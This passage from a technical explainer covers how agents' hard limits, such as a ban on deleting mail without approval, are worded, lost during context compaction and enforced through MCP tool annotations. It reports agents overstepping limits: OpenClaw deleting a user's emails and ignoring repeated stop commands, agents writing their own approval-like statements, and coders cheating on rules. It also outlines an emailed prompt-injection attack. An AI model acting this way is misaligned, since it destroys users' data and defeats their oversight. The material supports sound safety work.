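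A reason can also narrow a rule by accident. An agent told "Never delete an email without approval, because some messages are legal records" could delete a newsletter without asking, since a newsletter clearly isn't a legal record. The developer can prevent this by adding "This applies even to messages that look worthless."

### "Do not" and "do instead"

*Think Before You Act* also recommends telling an agent what to do rather than what not to do, where possible. The marker-comment experiment gives this some support, but both its direct instruction and its "never" version required the same positive action. The mail agent, by contrast, must refrain from something, and rewriting its rule as a positive instruction can change the rule's meaning.

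For example, "Move unwanted messages to the archive" gives the agent another way to tidy the inbox, so it has less reason to delete messages. But it doesn't forbid deletion, and an agent might archive some messages and delete others. A developer can include both the prohibition and the alternative: "Never delete an email without the user's approval. Archive unwanted messages instead." Tang's web-styling constraint also named a forbidden method and a required one, and models often ignored it. An alternative therefore won't help much if it conflicts with the rest of the task.

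Another positive wording is a list of permitted actions: "You may read, label and archive messages. Ask before doing anything else." The agent then has to ask before using filters, emptying the trash or deleting messages in a way the developer never thought of. It will also ask about harmless actions that aren't on the list, so this wording suits an agent with a narrow job better than a general assistant. None of the experiments described here compares such a list with a prohibition.

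### Emphasis and urgency

Developers often put important rules in capitals or add words like "CRITICAL". In the studies of warning labels, stronger wording had mixed effects on people. The evidence from language models is mostly about how well they write code, which is a separate question from whether strict wording helps them keep to a limit throughout a long session.

In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) gave five older OpenAI models 164 programming problems, with every combination of three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency. At the middle level of urgency, they asked for thoroughness and accuracy. At the highest, they described an emergency and threatened the loss of a job.

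Urgency had a modest effect on average. GPT-4o-mini's share of correct answers rose from 76.6 percent with no urgency to 80.2 percent at the highest level, while GPT-4.1's barely changed, from 88.7 to 89.1 percent.

The effects of different features didn't simply add up. Jadhav and colleagues calculated an interaction for each combination of format, persona and urgency:

interaction = actual score − (plain score + format effect + persona effect + urgency effect)

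For GPT-4o-mini, the separate effects of JSON, an expert persona and moderate urgency add up to a predicted score of 85.4 percent. The actual score with all three was 73.2 percent, an interaction of −12.2 points. The paper describes this as degradation, but the model scored 73.8 percent with a plain prompt, a difference of only one problem. The combination cancelled the gains from the individual features. The two GPT-4.1 models showed no such pattern on average.

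In *Do Influence Tactics Matter?*, Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found a clearer downside to pressure, including urgent wording, which was associated with less correct and less secure code. They wrote programming requests using eight tactics that people use to persuade each other, pressure among them, and collected about 180,000 answers from five open-weight models. The two studies used different models and wordings, so they don't necessarily conflict, but together they give a developer little reason to expect pressure to improve an agent's work.

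Neither study measured obedience to a prohibition. In the AISI replay, the researchers added the prohibition and its all-capitals heading together, so the result can't show whether the capitals mattered.

Urgency in the user's request may be a bigger problem than a lack of emphasis in the rule. Okamoto and colleagues had a simulated employee mention a deadline when asking for a supplier. With the neutral version of the environmental rule and a small fine, compliance fell to 9 percent or less in all twelve models. Some models rarely complied even without the deadline, with Gemini at 10 percent and Grok at 8 percent. The neutral version is also a weak form of the rule, and a direct command might have kept compliance higher.

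A system prompt that emphasizes speed ("Clear the backlog as fast as possible") may weaken the deletion rule further down. For a developer, removing the urgent wording is probably a safer first step than putting the rule in capitals.

### Scope and exceptions

A rule's scope can include who may override it. Okamoto and colleagues tested this by adding an instruction to follow all applicable laws "regardless of user request". They had employees try nine kinds of pressure, including deadlines, claims of authority and appeals to save money. With no fine or a small one, the instruction raised average compliance across these tactics by 76 points for Grok and 63 for Nemotron, but by only 9 for Mistral and 7 for GLM.

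With a neutral rule and a small fine, the same instruction brought only Qwen 3.5 back to 100 percent under deadline pressure. GPT-OSS reached 45 percent, and three models stayed at zero. One sentence about scope can help a lot against some kinds of pressure in some models, but it doesn't reliably make models follow the rule.

This sentence addressed who could override the rule. It may also matter whether the agent understands which actions the rule covers, as the example of the coding agent that avoided most of `urllib` but still used one part of it shows. Naming the easily missed cases, such as filters and the trash folder, takes few tokens and removes a possible misunderstanding, though its effect on compliance is unknown.

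Exceptions are risky because an agent trying to finish a task may apply them too broadly. In another part of the experiment, the prompt included a manager's general permission to choose any supplier. A manager can't waive a state regulation, but compliance fell to zero in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and fine level. The models may have treated the freedom to choose suppliers as permission to ignore the rule.

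An instruction such as "use your judgement about what to keep" could do the same to the deletion rule. An agent might take it as approval for every message, even though it doesn't mention approval. The developer can add that general instructions never count as approval and that the user must approve specific messages.

A written exception is also safer if the agent can check whether it applies. "Drafts that you wrote yourself in this session" has two conditions that the agent can usually confirm from its own history. "Messages that are clearly unimportant" depends on the agent's judgement, and an agent trying to empty an inbox has a reason to count more messages as unimportant.

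## What happens to a limit in a long session

An agent can check whether it wrote a draft "in this session" only while it has a record of the session. When a session outgrows the context window, the host replaces that record with a summary, which may omit the user's limits. Even when a limit remains in the context, agents can follow it less reliably as more text builds up around it.

### How compaction works

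Every email that an agent lists and every command that it runs adds text to the conversation history. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe how most coding agents deal with a full context window:

1. The host keeps count of the tokens in the history.
2. When the count reaches a threshold, usually 90 to 95 percent of the window, the host asks a model to summarize the work so far. This is normally the same model that is doing the task.
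3. The host discards the history and starts a fresh context with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue.
4. The agent carries on from the summary. If the window fills up again, the next summary condenses the previous one along with the newer work.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Context Compaction* that models summarized histories of about 100,000 tokens in roughly 350 to 860 tokens. Their summaries of 10,000-token histories were nearly as long as those, so the summary of a longer session has to fit more information into about the same space.

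The host usually asks for whatever the agent needs to carry on. Anthropic's standard prompt lists "the state, next steps, learnings etc." and doesn't mention constraints. A limit is easy to leave out because the task makes sense without it. Salle and colleagues suspect that models write down what they need to continue, and an agent needs the limit only to continue correctly. A coding agent can reread its files to see what it has built, but a limit that the user typed into the chat may exist only in the discarded history, where the agent can't look it up.

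Whether a limit still holds after compaction therefore depends heavily on where it was placed. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave three models the same rules in different places and measured how much more often the models broke them after compaction. The increase was 50 percentage points for rules in a user's instruction, 45 for an entry in the agent's memory and 33 for text returned by a tool. It was zero for the system message, which the host had kept out of the summary. Tool descriptions should be similarly safe if the host sends them again with every request, but Chen didn't test them.

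### The email-deletion incident

Summer Yue gave OpenClaw its limit in a chat message. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the size of Yue's main inbox triggered the compaction, and the agent then started trashing and archiving messages without first showing a plan.

Willison describes screenshots in which Yue ordered the agent to stop three times within about two minutes, finally writing "STOP OPENCLAW", while it kept running commands. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) includes Yue's report of having to terminate the agent on the Mac mini that hosted it.

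Yue's own explanation is that compaction lost the instruction, but there may have been other causes. In remarks quoted by Windows Central, Yue said that before the incident they had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions they could find in the agent's files, and wondered whether one had remained. Compaction also doesn't explain why the stop messages failed, since Yue sent them after it had happened.

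### A controlled version of the incident

The incident prompted Wang and colleagues to run an experiment with a mailbox of 460 messages, most of them from the public email archive of Enron, the bankrupt energy company. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to suggest deletions and told it "don't act until I tell you to". The host did not block the deletion tool.

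The host compacted the history once, at 100,000 tokens, using the same summary prompt as OpenClaw. A scripted user then sent a message such as "Keep going" without approving anything. In another version, this message also repeated the limit.

| Stage | Sessions with an unauthorized deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the limit restated | 13 of 100 |

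OpenClaw's prompt has a heading for "Constraints & Preferences", but the summary kept the limit in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted mail in 2 of those 25 sessions (8 percent) and in 28 of the other 75 (37 percent).

Losing the limit explains many of the deletions, but not all. Even with the limit restated, one agent wrote its own statement resembling approval and then deleted an email. Another asked for confirmation but called the deletion tool in the same turn, and eventually deleted eight emails.

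The 100 sessions came from only 20 runs, each continued in five ways after compaction. Even if 20 independent runs produced no deletions, the true deletion rate could be as high as 14 percent. No group continued with the full history, so some of the increase might come from reaching a later stage of the task.

Chen did include such a group. Seven models worked under rules such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. They never broke a rule when they had the full history, but did so in 30 percent of runs after compaction. For one model, GLM-5.1, Chen also edited the summary directly. The agent broke the rule in 60 percent of runs when the summary omitted it, and in none when Chen put it back. This is strong evidence that the missing rule caused the violations.

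Compaction most affected rules that only the user or company had reason to want. It raised violations of these rules by 50 points, compared with 6 points for rules that models often follow anyway, such as not destroying a live database. Deleting old newsletters is normal for a mail agent, so the agent has little reason to hold back once the user's limit is gone.

Which model wrote the summary also mattered. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7 percent of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53 percent when it worked from DeepSeek's. A developer who uses a cheaper model for summaries should test whether those summaries keep the limits.

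### How often summaries keep a limit

Wang and colleagues also built ConPact, a larger test of side constraints, their term for user instructions that govern how to do a task and stay in force for the rest of the session. They wrote 15 constraints, covering actions, information, process, preferences and output format. One of the action constraints told the agent to draft emails but never send them.

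They added each constraint to 50 long histories in each of three settings: an agent using tools, a long research task and an ordinary chat. This gave 750 cases per setting for most methods of compaction. In the main test, the constraint appeared once, in the user's first message. GPT-5.4 judged whether the compacted text still contained it, and agreed with a human on all 50 examples that they checked. The figures show retention, the percentage of constraints still present:

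| Method of compaction | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes individual tokens | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4, Anthropic's prompt | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
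| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

The 17 percent average is a poor guide to any particular agent, because GPT-5.4-mini averages about 50 percent and the other methods about 6 percent. With the same prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept nearly every constraint in the research setting but lost nearly every one in chat. The chat histories combined many separate conversations, so a model could easily treat an instruction at the start as part of a finished topic. GPT-5.4-mini was also tested on longer histories (220,000 tokens) and fewer cases.

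The researchers also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real requests to fix software. No method kept more than 28.6 percent of them.

To see whether the loss changed behaviour, they asked a model to choose between an answer that obeyed the constraint and one that broke it. A model can choose the obedient answer by luck, so they calculated effective retention:

effective retention = (*c* − *b*) / (*u* − *b*)

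Here *c* is compliance after compaction, *b* is compliance when the model never saw the constraint, and *u* is compliance when the constraint comes right after the summary. For gpt-oss with OpenClaw's prompt in the tool-use setting, the summary preserved (60.7 − 46.1) / (98.4 − 46.1), or about 28 percent, of the effect the constraint could have had.

In a smaller test, the model wrote its own replies and tool calls. It followed the constraint 73.4 percent of the time when it had the full history, 31.8 percent after compaction, and 99.7 percent when the constraint was placed after the summary.

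### Position, repetition and framing

A limit is more likely to survive if the user states it shortly before compaction. These are the retention percentages for gpt-oss with OpenClaw's prompt in the tool-use setting:

| Position of the limit | 50,000-token history | 100,000-token history |
|---|---|---|
| First user message | 59 | 36 |
| Middle user message | 70 | 57 |
| Last user message | 81 | 80 |

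Wang and colleagues attribute this to the distance between the limit and the request for a summary, which comes right after the history. Halving the history brings an early limit much closer to that request but barely moves a late one, which fits the numbers. Yue gave the instruction at the start of a long job, the worst of these positions.

Repeating a limit also helped. In chats that gpt-oss summarized, retention rose quickly over the first 10 repetitions and levelled off by about 30. A host could get some of this benefit by repeating the limit only once, just before it asks for the summary.

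The researchers tried two ways of framing a constraint. A direct framing began with "For the rest of this session", and a strict one began with "This is an important constraint:". Retention in the tool-use setting was as follows:

| Framing | Qwen3, Anthropic's prompt | gpt-oss, Anthropic's prompt | gpt-oss, OpenClaw's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9% | 9.1% | 24.4% |
| Direct | 2.1% | 18.5% | 36.3% |
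| Strict | 2.0% | 22.0% | 38.3% |
| Both | 2.5% | 24.1% | 37.1% |

Either phrase raised gpt-oss's retention by 9 to 14 points, but using both added little more. Even with the best combination, more than 60 percent of the constraints were lost, so a developer can't solve the problem with emphasis.

### Newer models and repeated summaries

Stronger models keep more of the rules when a session is summarized, though not reliably. Salle and colleagues had models rebuild existing programs under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The summaries omitted an average of 0.51 of the three rules for Claude Opus 4.6, 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The summary prompt had asked for constraints that should persist.

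The losses add up because nothing restores a rule once a summary has dropped it. On average across the models, 0.92 rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. Tang's coder agent could work from another agent's restatement of the constraints, but that involved only one hand-off. In Chen's tests, violations rose from zero to 78 percent over four rounds of compaction.

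The cheating that Salle and colleagues saw began before the first compaction, so missing rules didn't explain it. They suggest that the cheating could even have caused the omissions, since an agent that is already breaking a rule has little incentive to write it down.

They also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had stated 269 constraints. The next summary kept 81 percent of the constraints, far more than in ConPact. Summaries most often lost instructions about what not to do or touch, which would include "Never delete an email without the user's approval." The loss rate was 36.8 percent for these instructions, compared with 6.2 percent for those about what to build.

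A developer who measures only task completion may not notice. Compacting earlier and more often made no measurable difference to task scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

### Keeping limits in a separate list

The most effective remedy is to keep limits out of the summary. Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to read each user message as it arrived. If the message contained a lasting constraint, the model restated it in one sentence and added it to a list. After compaction, the host placed the whole list after the summary.

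| Setting | Constraints on the list | Compliance with summary alone | Compliance with summary and list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Research | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chat | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

Asking the summarizing model to preserve every constraint was much less effective. In chat, this raised retention from 1.3 to 24.8 percent for gpt-oss and from 3.3 to 37.6 percent for Qwen3. The small model's task is easier because it looks for constraints in one message at a time and doesn't summarize.

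The list was weakest on constraints on actions, which a mail agent needs most. It captured only 88.2 percent of them, compared with 97.1 percent of preferences. The procedure also has no step for removing a constraint that the user later lifts.

If the developer already knows the limit, the host can store the exact text and needn't rely on a model to find it. Chen calls this pinning. The host reinserted the rule after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens, and none of the seven models broke it in 189 runs. Pinning didn't make agents overcautious. They completed 99 percent of permitted requests, compared with 90 percent when the rule was in the full history.

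The list by Wang and colleagues is a structured file, but its entries are sentences. It works because it keeps the limits separate from the summary and places them after it, not because the limits are short. Replacing a sentence with a code could save at most a few dozen tokens per limit each time.

None of these experiments compared how well codes and prose survive compaction. A model might copy a distinctive tag such as `NO_DELETE` exactly, or might drop it as clutter. With an opaque code such as `M07`, a summary could also keep the code and lose the legend that explains it. A developer who uses codes should put the legend in the system prompt or on the separate list. A rule that a program enforces outside the prompt doesn't depend on the summary.

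### Limits that fade without compaction

An agent can break a limit even when its full history is kept. In the multiple-choice version of ConPact, gpt-oss complied 65.1 percent of the time in the tool-use setting when the constraint was still at the start of an uncompacted history, compared with about 98 percent when the constraint came at the end of a short summary.

Prohibitions may fade faster than requirements. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave agents eight formatting rules at the start of a debugging session and later asked for a detailed report. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73 percent of the time at turn 5 and 33 percent at turn 16. It included a required incident number every time.

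Three of the four models with detailed results showed this pattern, while Gemma 4 31B almost never broke a rule. The pattern may arise because each reply containing the incident number reminds the model to include it again, whereas obeying a ban adds no such reminder to the text. A ban on bullet points is also only a stand-in for a ban on deleting mail, and models could break the two at very different rates.

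A developer therefore shouldn't treat an agent's reliable use of a required phrase as evidence that it still obeys its prohibitions. Gamage recommends repeating the rules before compliance falls to 50 percent, which happened at about turn 11 for Mistral Large 3. For a hard limit, the host would have to repeat them much sooner.

### Many constraints at once

A limit may also be one of dozens of rules in the context. In AGENTIF, the 2025 test of long instructions from real agent applications, Qi and colleagues found that the best model followed 59.8 percent of individual constraints. No model followed every constraint in more than 27.2 percent of the instructions, and for instructions longer than 6,000 words the figure was close to zero.

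The leaderboard on the AgentIF website still listed no newer models in March 2026. *AgentIF-OneDay* (2026) tests complete agent products on everyday tasks, so despite its name it isn't an update to AgentIF.

The nearest equivalent for newer models is Vasileva's *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), which tested 15 models on writing tasks with between 1 and 12 constraints, such as avoiding a letter or using an exact number of paragraphs. GPT-5.5 did best, but once there were seven constraints, it met all of them at once less than half the time. Twelve of the models fell below half with three or fewer constraints.

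Adding constraints also made models less likely to follow each one. With *k* constraints, the average share that models satisfied was close to

72.0% × 0.922^(*k* − 1),

which gives 72 percent for one constraint and 41 percent for eight. Asking models to check and correct their answers delayed the point at which they failed half the time by only one or two constraints.

The deletion rule may suffer less than this formula suggests. Vasileva found that models had the most trouble with constraints they had to track throughout the answer and handled simple yes-or-no choices well. Deciding whether to call `delete_email` is closer to a yes-or-no choice, though the agent also has to remember whether the user has approved. In Chen's tests, agents never broke a pinned rule in 60 runs when the host listed it with 15 irrelevant rules. With so few runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 5 percent.

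## Labels that the host program reads

Compaction removes text from the model's context, but it can't remove labels that the host stores elsewhere, such as MCP's tool annotations. A mail server can label `delete_email` as destructive, and the host can check that label before every call, however long the session has lasted. The label protects the user's mail only if it is accurate and the host acts on it.

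### Four hints and their defaults

Annotations joined the protocol in March 2025. Apart from a display title, there are four, each either true or false:

| Annotation | Question | Default | For `delete_email` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave everything unchanged? | false | false |
| `destructiveHint` | Can its changes destroy something? | true | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | false | true |
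| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with anything external? | true | depends |

Deleting the same message twice has the same effect as deleting it once, so `idempotentHint` is true. The value of `openWorldHint` depends on what counts as external. The Model Context Protocol maintainers point out that this could mean anything outside a company's network or anything beyond the user's own machine.

`destructiveHint` matters only for tools that change something. In Model Context Protocol's reference for programmers, a value of false means the tool makes only additive updates. The author of a mail server could honestly mark `send_email` as non-destructive, because sending a message erases nothing. The hint therefore doesn't help a developer whose hard limit is "Never send an email without approval."

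If a server's author writes no annotations for a tool, the host should assume the worst, which is that the tool changes things, may destroy them, isn't safe to repeat and deals with the outside world.

The Model Context Protocol calls its annotations hints because it can't check them. Its specification requires hosts to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. When the annotations were first proposed, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a host could use a flag it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that hosts should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. The final version lets each host decide how much weight to give the annotations.

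Hosmer's rule works well with the cautious defaults. If a host ignores an unknown server's labels, it treats every tool as potentially destructive, so a false `readOnlyHint: true` gains the server's author nothing. The protection fails if the host trusts every server the user has installed, as the maintainers say most hosts do.

Hosts can also depart from the protocol's defaults. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, a developer can set a tool's policy to `always_ask`, which sends its calls to the developer's own approval function. In two of the toolkit's permission modes, an automatic classifier can approve some of these calls instead, unless the developer has set `destructiveHint` to true. The toolkit treats an unset hint as false, whereas the protocol treats it as true. A developer who leaves the hint unset, relying on the protocol's default, could therefore lose the approval step.

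### From the label to the confirmation dialog

In a host that uses the label, a deletion would go like this:

1. The host sends the mail server a `tools/list` request. The server returns the definition of `delete_email`, including its description, its input schema and `destructiveHint: true`.
2. The host gives the model the name, description and schema, and keeps the annotation for its own use.
3. The user asks for a tidy inbox, and the model requests a call to `delete_email` on message 4127.
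4. The host looks up the annotation. If it trusts the server and its policy is to confirm destructive calls, it shows the user a dialog.
5. If the user agrees, the host sends a `tools/call` request and the server deletes the message. If the user refuses, the host sends nothing.

The protocol recommends this dialog but doesn't require it. It also recommends showing the user a tool's inputs before the call. Here the only input is a number, and "Delete message 4127?" gives the user little information about the message. The host would need to look up the sender and subject line to make the question useful.

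Documentation for hosts suggests that the model usually doesn't see the annotations. Anthropic calls annotations "metadata, not enforcement" and says that Claude reads a tool's name, description and input schema. The protocol doesn't forbid hosts from showing annotations to the model, however, and some may. ak-coder's *Tool Annotations*, the documentation for a small coding agent, describes `idempotentHint` and `openWorldHint` as informational hints for the language model. It also says that the agent's confirmation policy covers tools that write files or run commands, whatever their hints.

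A developer should therefore set the hint and also put the deletion rule in the description or system prompt. The written rule can influence whether the model requests the call, but it won't make the host open a dialog.

The tool's name matters too, because by default Anthropic's toolkit first shows Claude a compact list of tool names and loads the full definitions only when needed. A model choosing from that list can tell much more about a tool named `delete_all_in_folder` than about one named `clean_folder`.

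### What servers declare

Many tools carry annotations, but few of the annotations identify a destructive tool. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, took a snapshot of the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026 and asked all 9,234 servers with a remote address for their tool lists. At least one tool was returned by 4,838 servers, for a total of 98,291 tools.

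Servers set `destructiveHint` on 65.8 percent of the tools. But most of those tools were also marked read-only, so the hint added nothing. One publisher supplied 45.0 percent of all the tools and set all four hints on every one, so Trofimov and Novikov also calculated the figures without it:

| Share of tools | All | Without that publisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hint set | 74.0% | 52.8% |
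| All four hints set | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| `destructiveHint` set on a read-only tool | 52.8% | 26.0% |
| `destructiveHint` set where it applies | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| Declared destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The publisher greatly inflates the figures for how often servers set hints, but barely changes the share of tools declared destructive.

A host that followed the protocol's defaults would treat at least 29.1 percent of tools as potentially destructive, rather than 3.1 percent, because it would have to include the 26.0 percent with no hints. It would treat roughly nine in ten of these tools this way because the label was missing, not because the server's author had warned of danger.

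The 3.1 percent probably understates how many tools are dangerous. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, had language models read the code of 40 MCP servers and judge every tool. They classed 319 of 1,519 tools, or 21 percent, as destructive. The two figures aren't directly comparable. Yao and colleagues also counted tools that send messages or run arbitrary commands as destructive, and the census left out servers without a remote address, such as those that run on the user's own machine.

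Yao and colleagues estimate from a larger sample that 70 percent of destructive tools have neither a destructive label nor a confirmation step in the server. Another 20 percent have the label but no confirmation step, so only the host or the model can prevent a mistake. Both estimates are rough, with 95 percent confidence intervals of 43 to 88 percent for the first and 6 to 44 percent for the second.

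### What hosts do with the label

Yao and colleagues examined the default behaviour of 41 popular open-source hosts (25 finished applications and 16 toolkits for building agents) and found that marking a tool as destructive had no effect in 39 of them. Some of the 39 asked for approval with or without the hint, and the rest ignored it. Of the other two, one used the annotations to decide whether to ask for approval, and one had a language model decide.

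Microsoft's *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot* says that another hint, `readOnlyHint`, affects whether the VS Code editor asks for confirmation in an older mode, which Microsoft will remove in February 2027. It warns developers not to assume that the hint skips approval in the current mode, and says that annotations "describe behavior, not permission grants".

Yao and colleagues then calculated what would happen if hosts used the labels. They paired each of 269 destructive tools with each of the 25 applications and checked whether a person had to approve the call. They compared the current defaults with a policy of asking about every tool unless its label says that it is read-only or non-destructive:

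| Share of application–tool pairs | Current defaults | Ask unless labelled safe |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive tool runs without approval | 60.7% | 5.4% |
| Harmless tool triggers a prompt | 32.5% | 82.6% |

Labelling a tool as destructive changes nothing under this policy, because the host prompts the user before running an unlabelled tool anyway. Only the labels on safe tools matter, since they let the host skip the prompt. This fits the maintainers' advice that server authors set `readOnlyHint: true` on tools that only read and `destructiveHint: false` on tools that only add things.

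Better labels on harmless tools would also reduce the policy's main drawback. If an application asks about almost everything, users may start approving requests without reading them, as people do with frequent warnings. But the 82.6 percent figure covers only harmless tools that a program had flagged as possibly destructive, for example because of a verb such as "send" or "execute" in the name. A simple search tool is more likely to carry a read-only label.

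The figures are also counts of pairs of applications and tools, not of actual calls or users. The 60.7 percent depends on which applications are in the sample, and falls to 47.5 percent when seven closed-source ones are added. The gain from the policy is so large that these details are unlikely to reverse it, but the study doesn't show how many harmful calls people would catch.

### What one label per tool can't express

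A label describes what a tool can do, while a hard limit describes what the agent may do. The label on `delete_email` is the same whether the agent is deleting a newsletter, a contract or a draft it wrote itself, although the full warning makes an exception for the draft.

A dialog can enforce the condition "without the user's approval", because the user gives or refuses approval in the dialog. It works less well for a rule such as "Never delete mail about an open contract." The host can show the message, but the user can't learn from the label or the dialog whether the contract is still open.

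One label also has to cover everything a tool does. The database tool `execute_sql` in Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* can create a table, remove one customer's record or delete an entire dataset, and `destructiveHint: true` gives the same warning for all three. A tool that runs terminal commands, like the one OpenClaw used to delete Yue's emails, has the same problem.

The label doesn't describe how bad the damage could be either. `destructiveHint` has the same value for a tool that moves mail to the trash and one that erases it permanently, if the author regards both as destructive. The hints don't indicate whether the action can be undone or whether its success can be checked.

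Other risks come from combinations of tools. Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send information out. A mail agent often has all three. An attacker can email it instructions to search the inbox for passwords and forward them, and the model may comply. The maintainers say that `search_emails` is neither safe nor dangerous on its own. Each tool could be accurately labelled and still contribute to the theft.

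Actions that are harmless on their own can also add up to something forbidden. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with a travel budget of €1,500 that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, for a total of €1,600. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the user has paid for a flight and has nowhere to stay. No label on either booking tool could prevent this, because the host has to keep track of the total. A mail agent limited to deleting 50 messages a day would need a similar count.

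### Proposals for more labels

Several developers have proposed changes to make the labels more precise, each in a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), the protocol's formal way of suggesting a change.

*SEP-1862*, which Sam Morrow of GitHub posted in November 2025 (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), proposes that a host could ask for a label that fits a particular call. Its example is a tool called `manage_files`, whose author must label it destructive even though it can also read files. Before making a call, the host would send the server the tool's name and the intended arguments. If the action was "read", the server would return a read-only label, and the host could skip the dialog.

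This would make labels more useful for tools that do many things, but it would require an extra request before some calls. The host would still have to trust the server's answer. Morrow also complains that models avoid tools marked "destructive", which suggests that some hosts do show models the label.

Morrow also drafted SEP-1913 with Robert Reichel of OpenAI. It would attach labels to data as well as tools. A server could mark a search result as private or as coming from an untrusted source, and that mark would stay with the session. The host could then require approval before the agent sent anything out. Kapil Sharma of Microsoft, posting as kapil8811, submitted trial code for this proposal in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*. The code also includes labels for the severity of an outcome.

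Simpler ideas would add more yes-or-no hints. A Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post describes two that would help a mail agent:

- `reversibleHint` would separate moving a message to the trash from deleting it permanently.
- `egressHint` would mark tools that can send data out. `openWorldHint` currently covers these as well as tools that only read outside content.

The Model Context Protocol hasn't adopted any of these annotation proposals. Its *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to the four hints in the July 2026 revision. As of 28 November 2026, its index of accepted and final proposals included none of these proposals. Developers from several companies have formed a group to study them, but under the protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, the group can only make recommendations.

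One reason for the slow pace is that the maintainers want to keep the vocabulary small. In a blog post of March 2026, they suggest asking of every new label what a host would do differently because of it. If there is no answer, the label probably doesn't belong in the protocol. Each existing hint has at least one possible use:

| Label | What a host could do |
|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint: true` | Skip the dialog |
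| `destructiveHint: true` | Show a warning |
| `idempotentHint: true` | Retry a failed call |
| `openWorldHint: true` | Treat the result as untrusted |

`reversibleHint` would pass this test, since a host could let the agent move messages to the trash but ask before letting it erase them. But hosts may not act on a label that passes. `destructiveHint` passes, and 39 of the 41 hosts in the study by Yao and colleagues did nothing with it.

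A private label such as `NO_DELETE` or `M07` doesn't work across the protocol as a whole, because other developers' hosts wouldn't recognize it. But a company that writes both the server and the host can put its own codes in each tool's `_meta` field, which is for custom information, and program the host to act on them. Even opaque codes work in this case.

The maintainers also ask whether a proposed label is a hint or a contract. A hint should remain useful even if some servers get it wrong. If safety depends on the label being true, they recommend enforcing the limit another way, such as with access controls or a sandbox. Labels can still be inputs to formal rules that a program checks.

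### When labels and descriptions are false

In the 5.4 percent of pairs that would still run without approval, the destructive tool is labelled as safe. The figure is the same in every host, so about one in twenty destructive tools has such a label and no confirmation step in the server. Yao and colleagues' program missed many destructive tools, and including them raises the figure to at least 10.6 percent across all 41 hosts.

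Some of these labels may be correct. Yao and colleagues counted sending a message as destructive, but the protocol's definition allows a tool's author to call it an additive change. People who checked a sample of the classifications also found that the language models had called some harmless or reversible actions destructive. A host could catch tools wrongly marked non-destructive by requiring approval for every tool except read-only ones, but it would have to ask for approval more often.

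A host can't easily replace the labels with a search for suspicious words. Yao and colleagues' program searched tool names for verbs such as "delete" and descriptions for warnings, and it also looked for destructive labels and confirmation code. In the 40 servers they examined in full, it found the definitions of 188 destructive tools but flagged only 54 of them.

The description that the model reads may be wrong too. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the descriptions of 19,200 tools with their code, using a language model to judge whether they matched. It found a mismatch in 9.93 percent of the tools, and 35 percent of the 2,214 servers had at least one. Another 11.3 percent of the tools had no description.

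The true rate may be somewhat higher. A manual check of 400 verdicts found 8 false alarms among 200 reported mismatches and 5 missed mismatches among 200 reported matches. If these error rates hold for the whole collection, there are about 2,200 mismatches, or 13 percent of the tools with a description.

The most common kind of mismatch, at 35.4 percent, was a description of behavior that the code didn't implement. According to its description, one tool for placing orders on a financial exchange would show a confirmation prompt requiring the user's explicit approval, but the code placed the order immediately. Such a description may be worse than none, because a model could reasonably call the tool early on the assumption that the user would have a chance to stop it.

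In about a quarter of the mismatches, the main problem was a side effect that the description didn't mention. One tool was described as a local PDF converter but uploaded the files to an outside service. A rule such as "Never send client documents outside the company" wouldn't stop an agent from using it, because the description implies that the files stay on the user's machine.

Many of these errors are probably accidents, such as when a developer changes the code and forgets to update the description. The 8.3 percent of servers with three or more mismatched tools accounted for 60.3 percent of the mismatches, so if a developer finds one false description, the server's other tools are worth checking.

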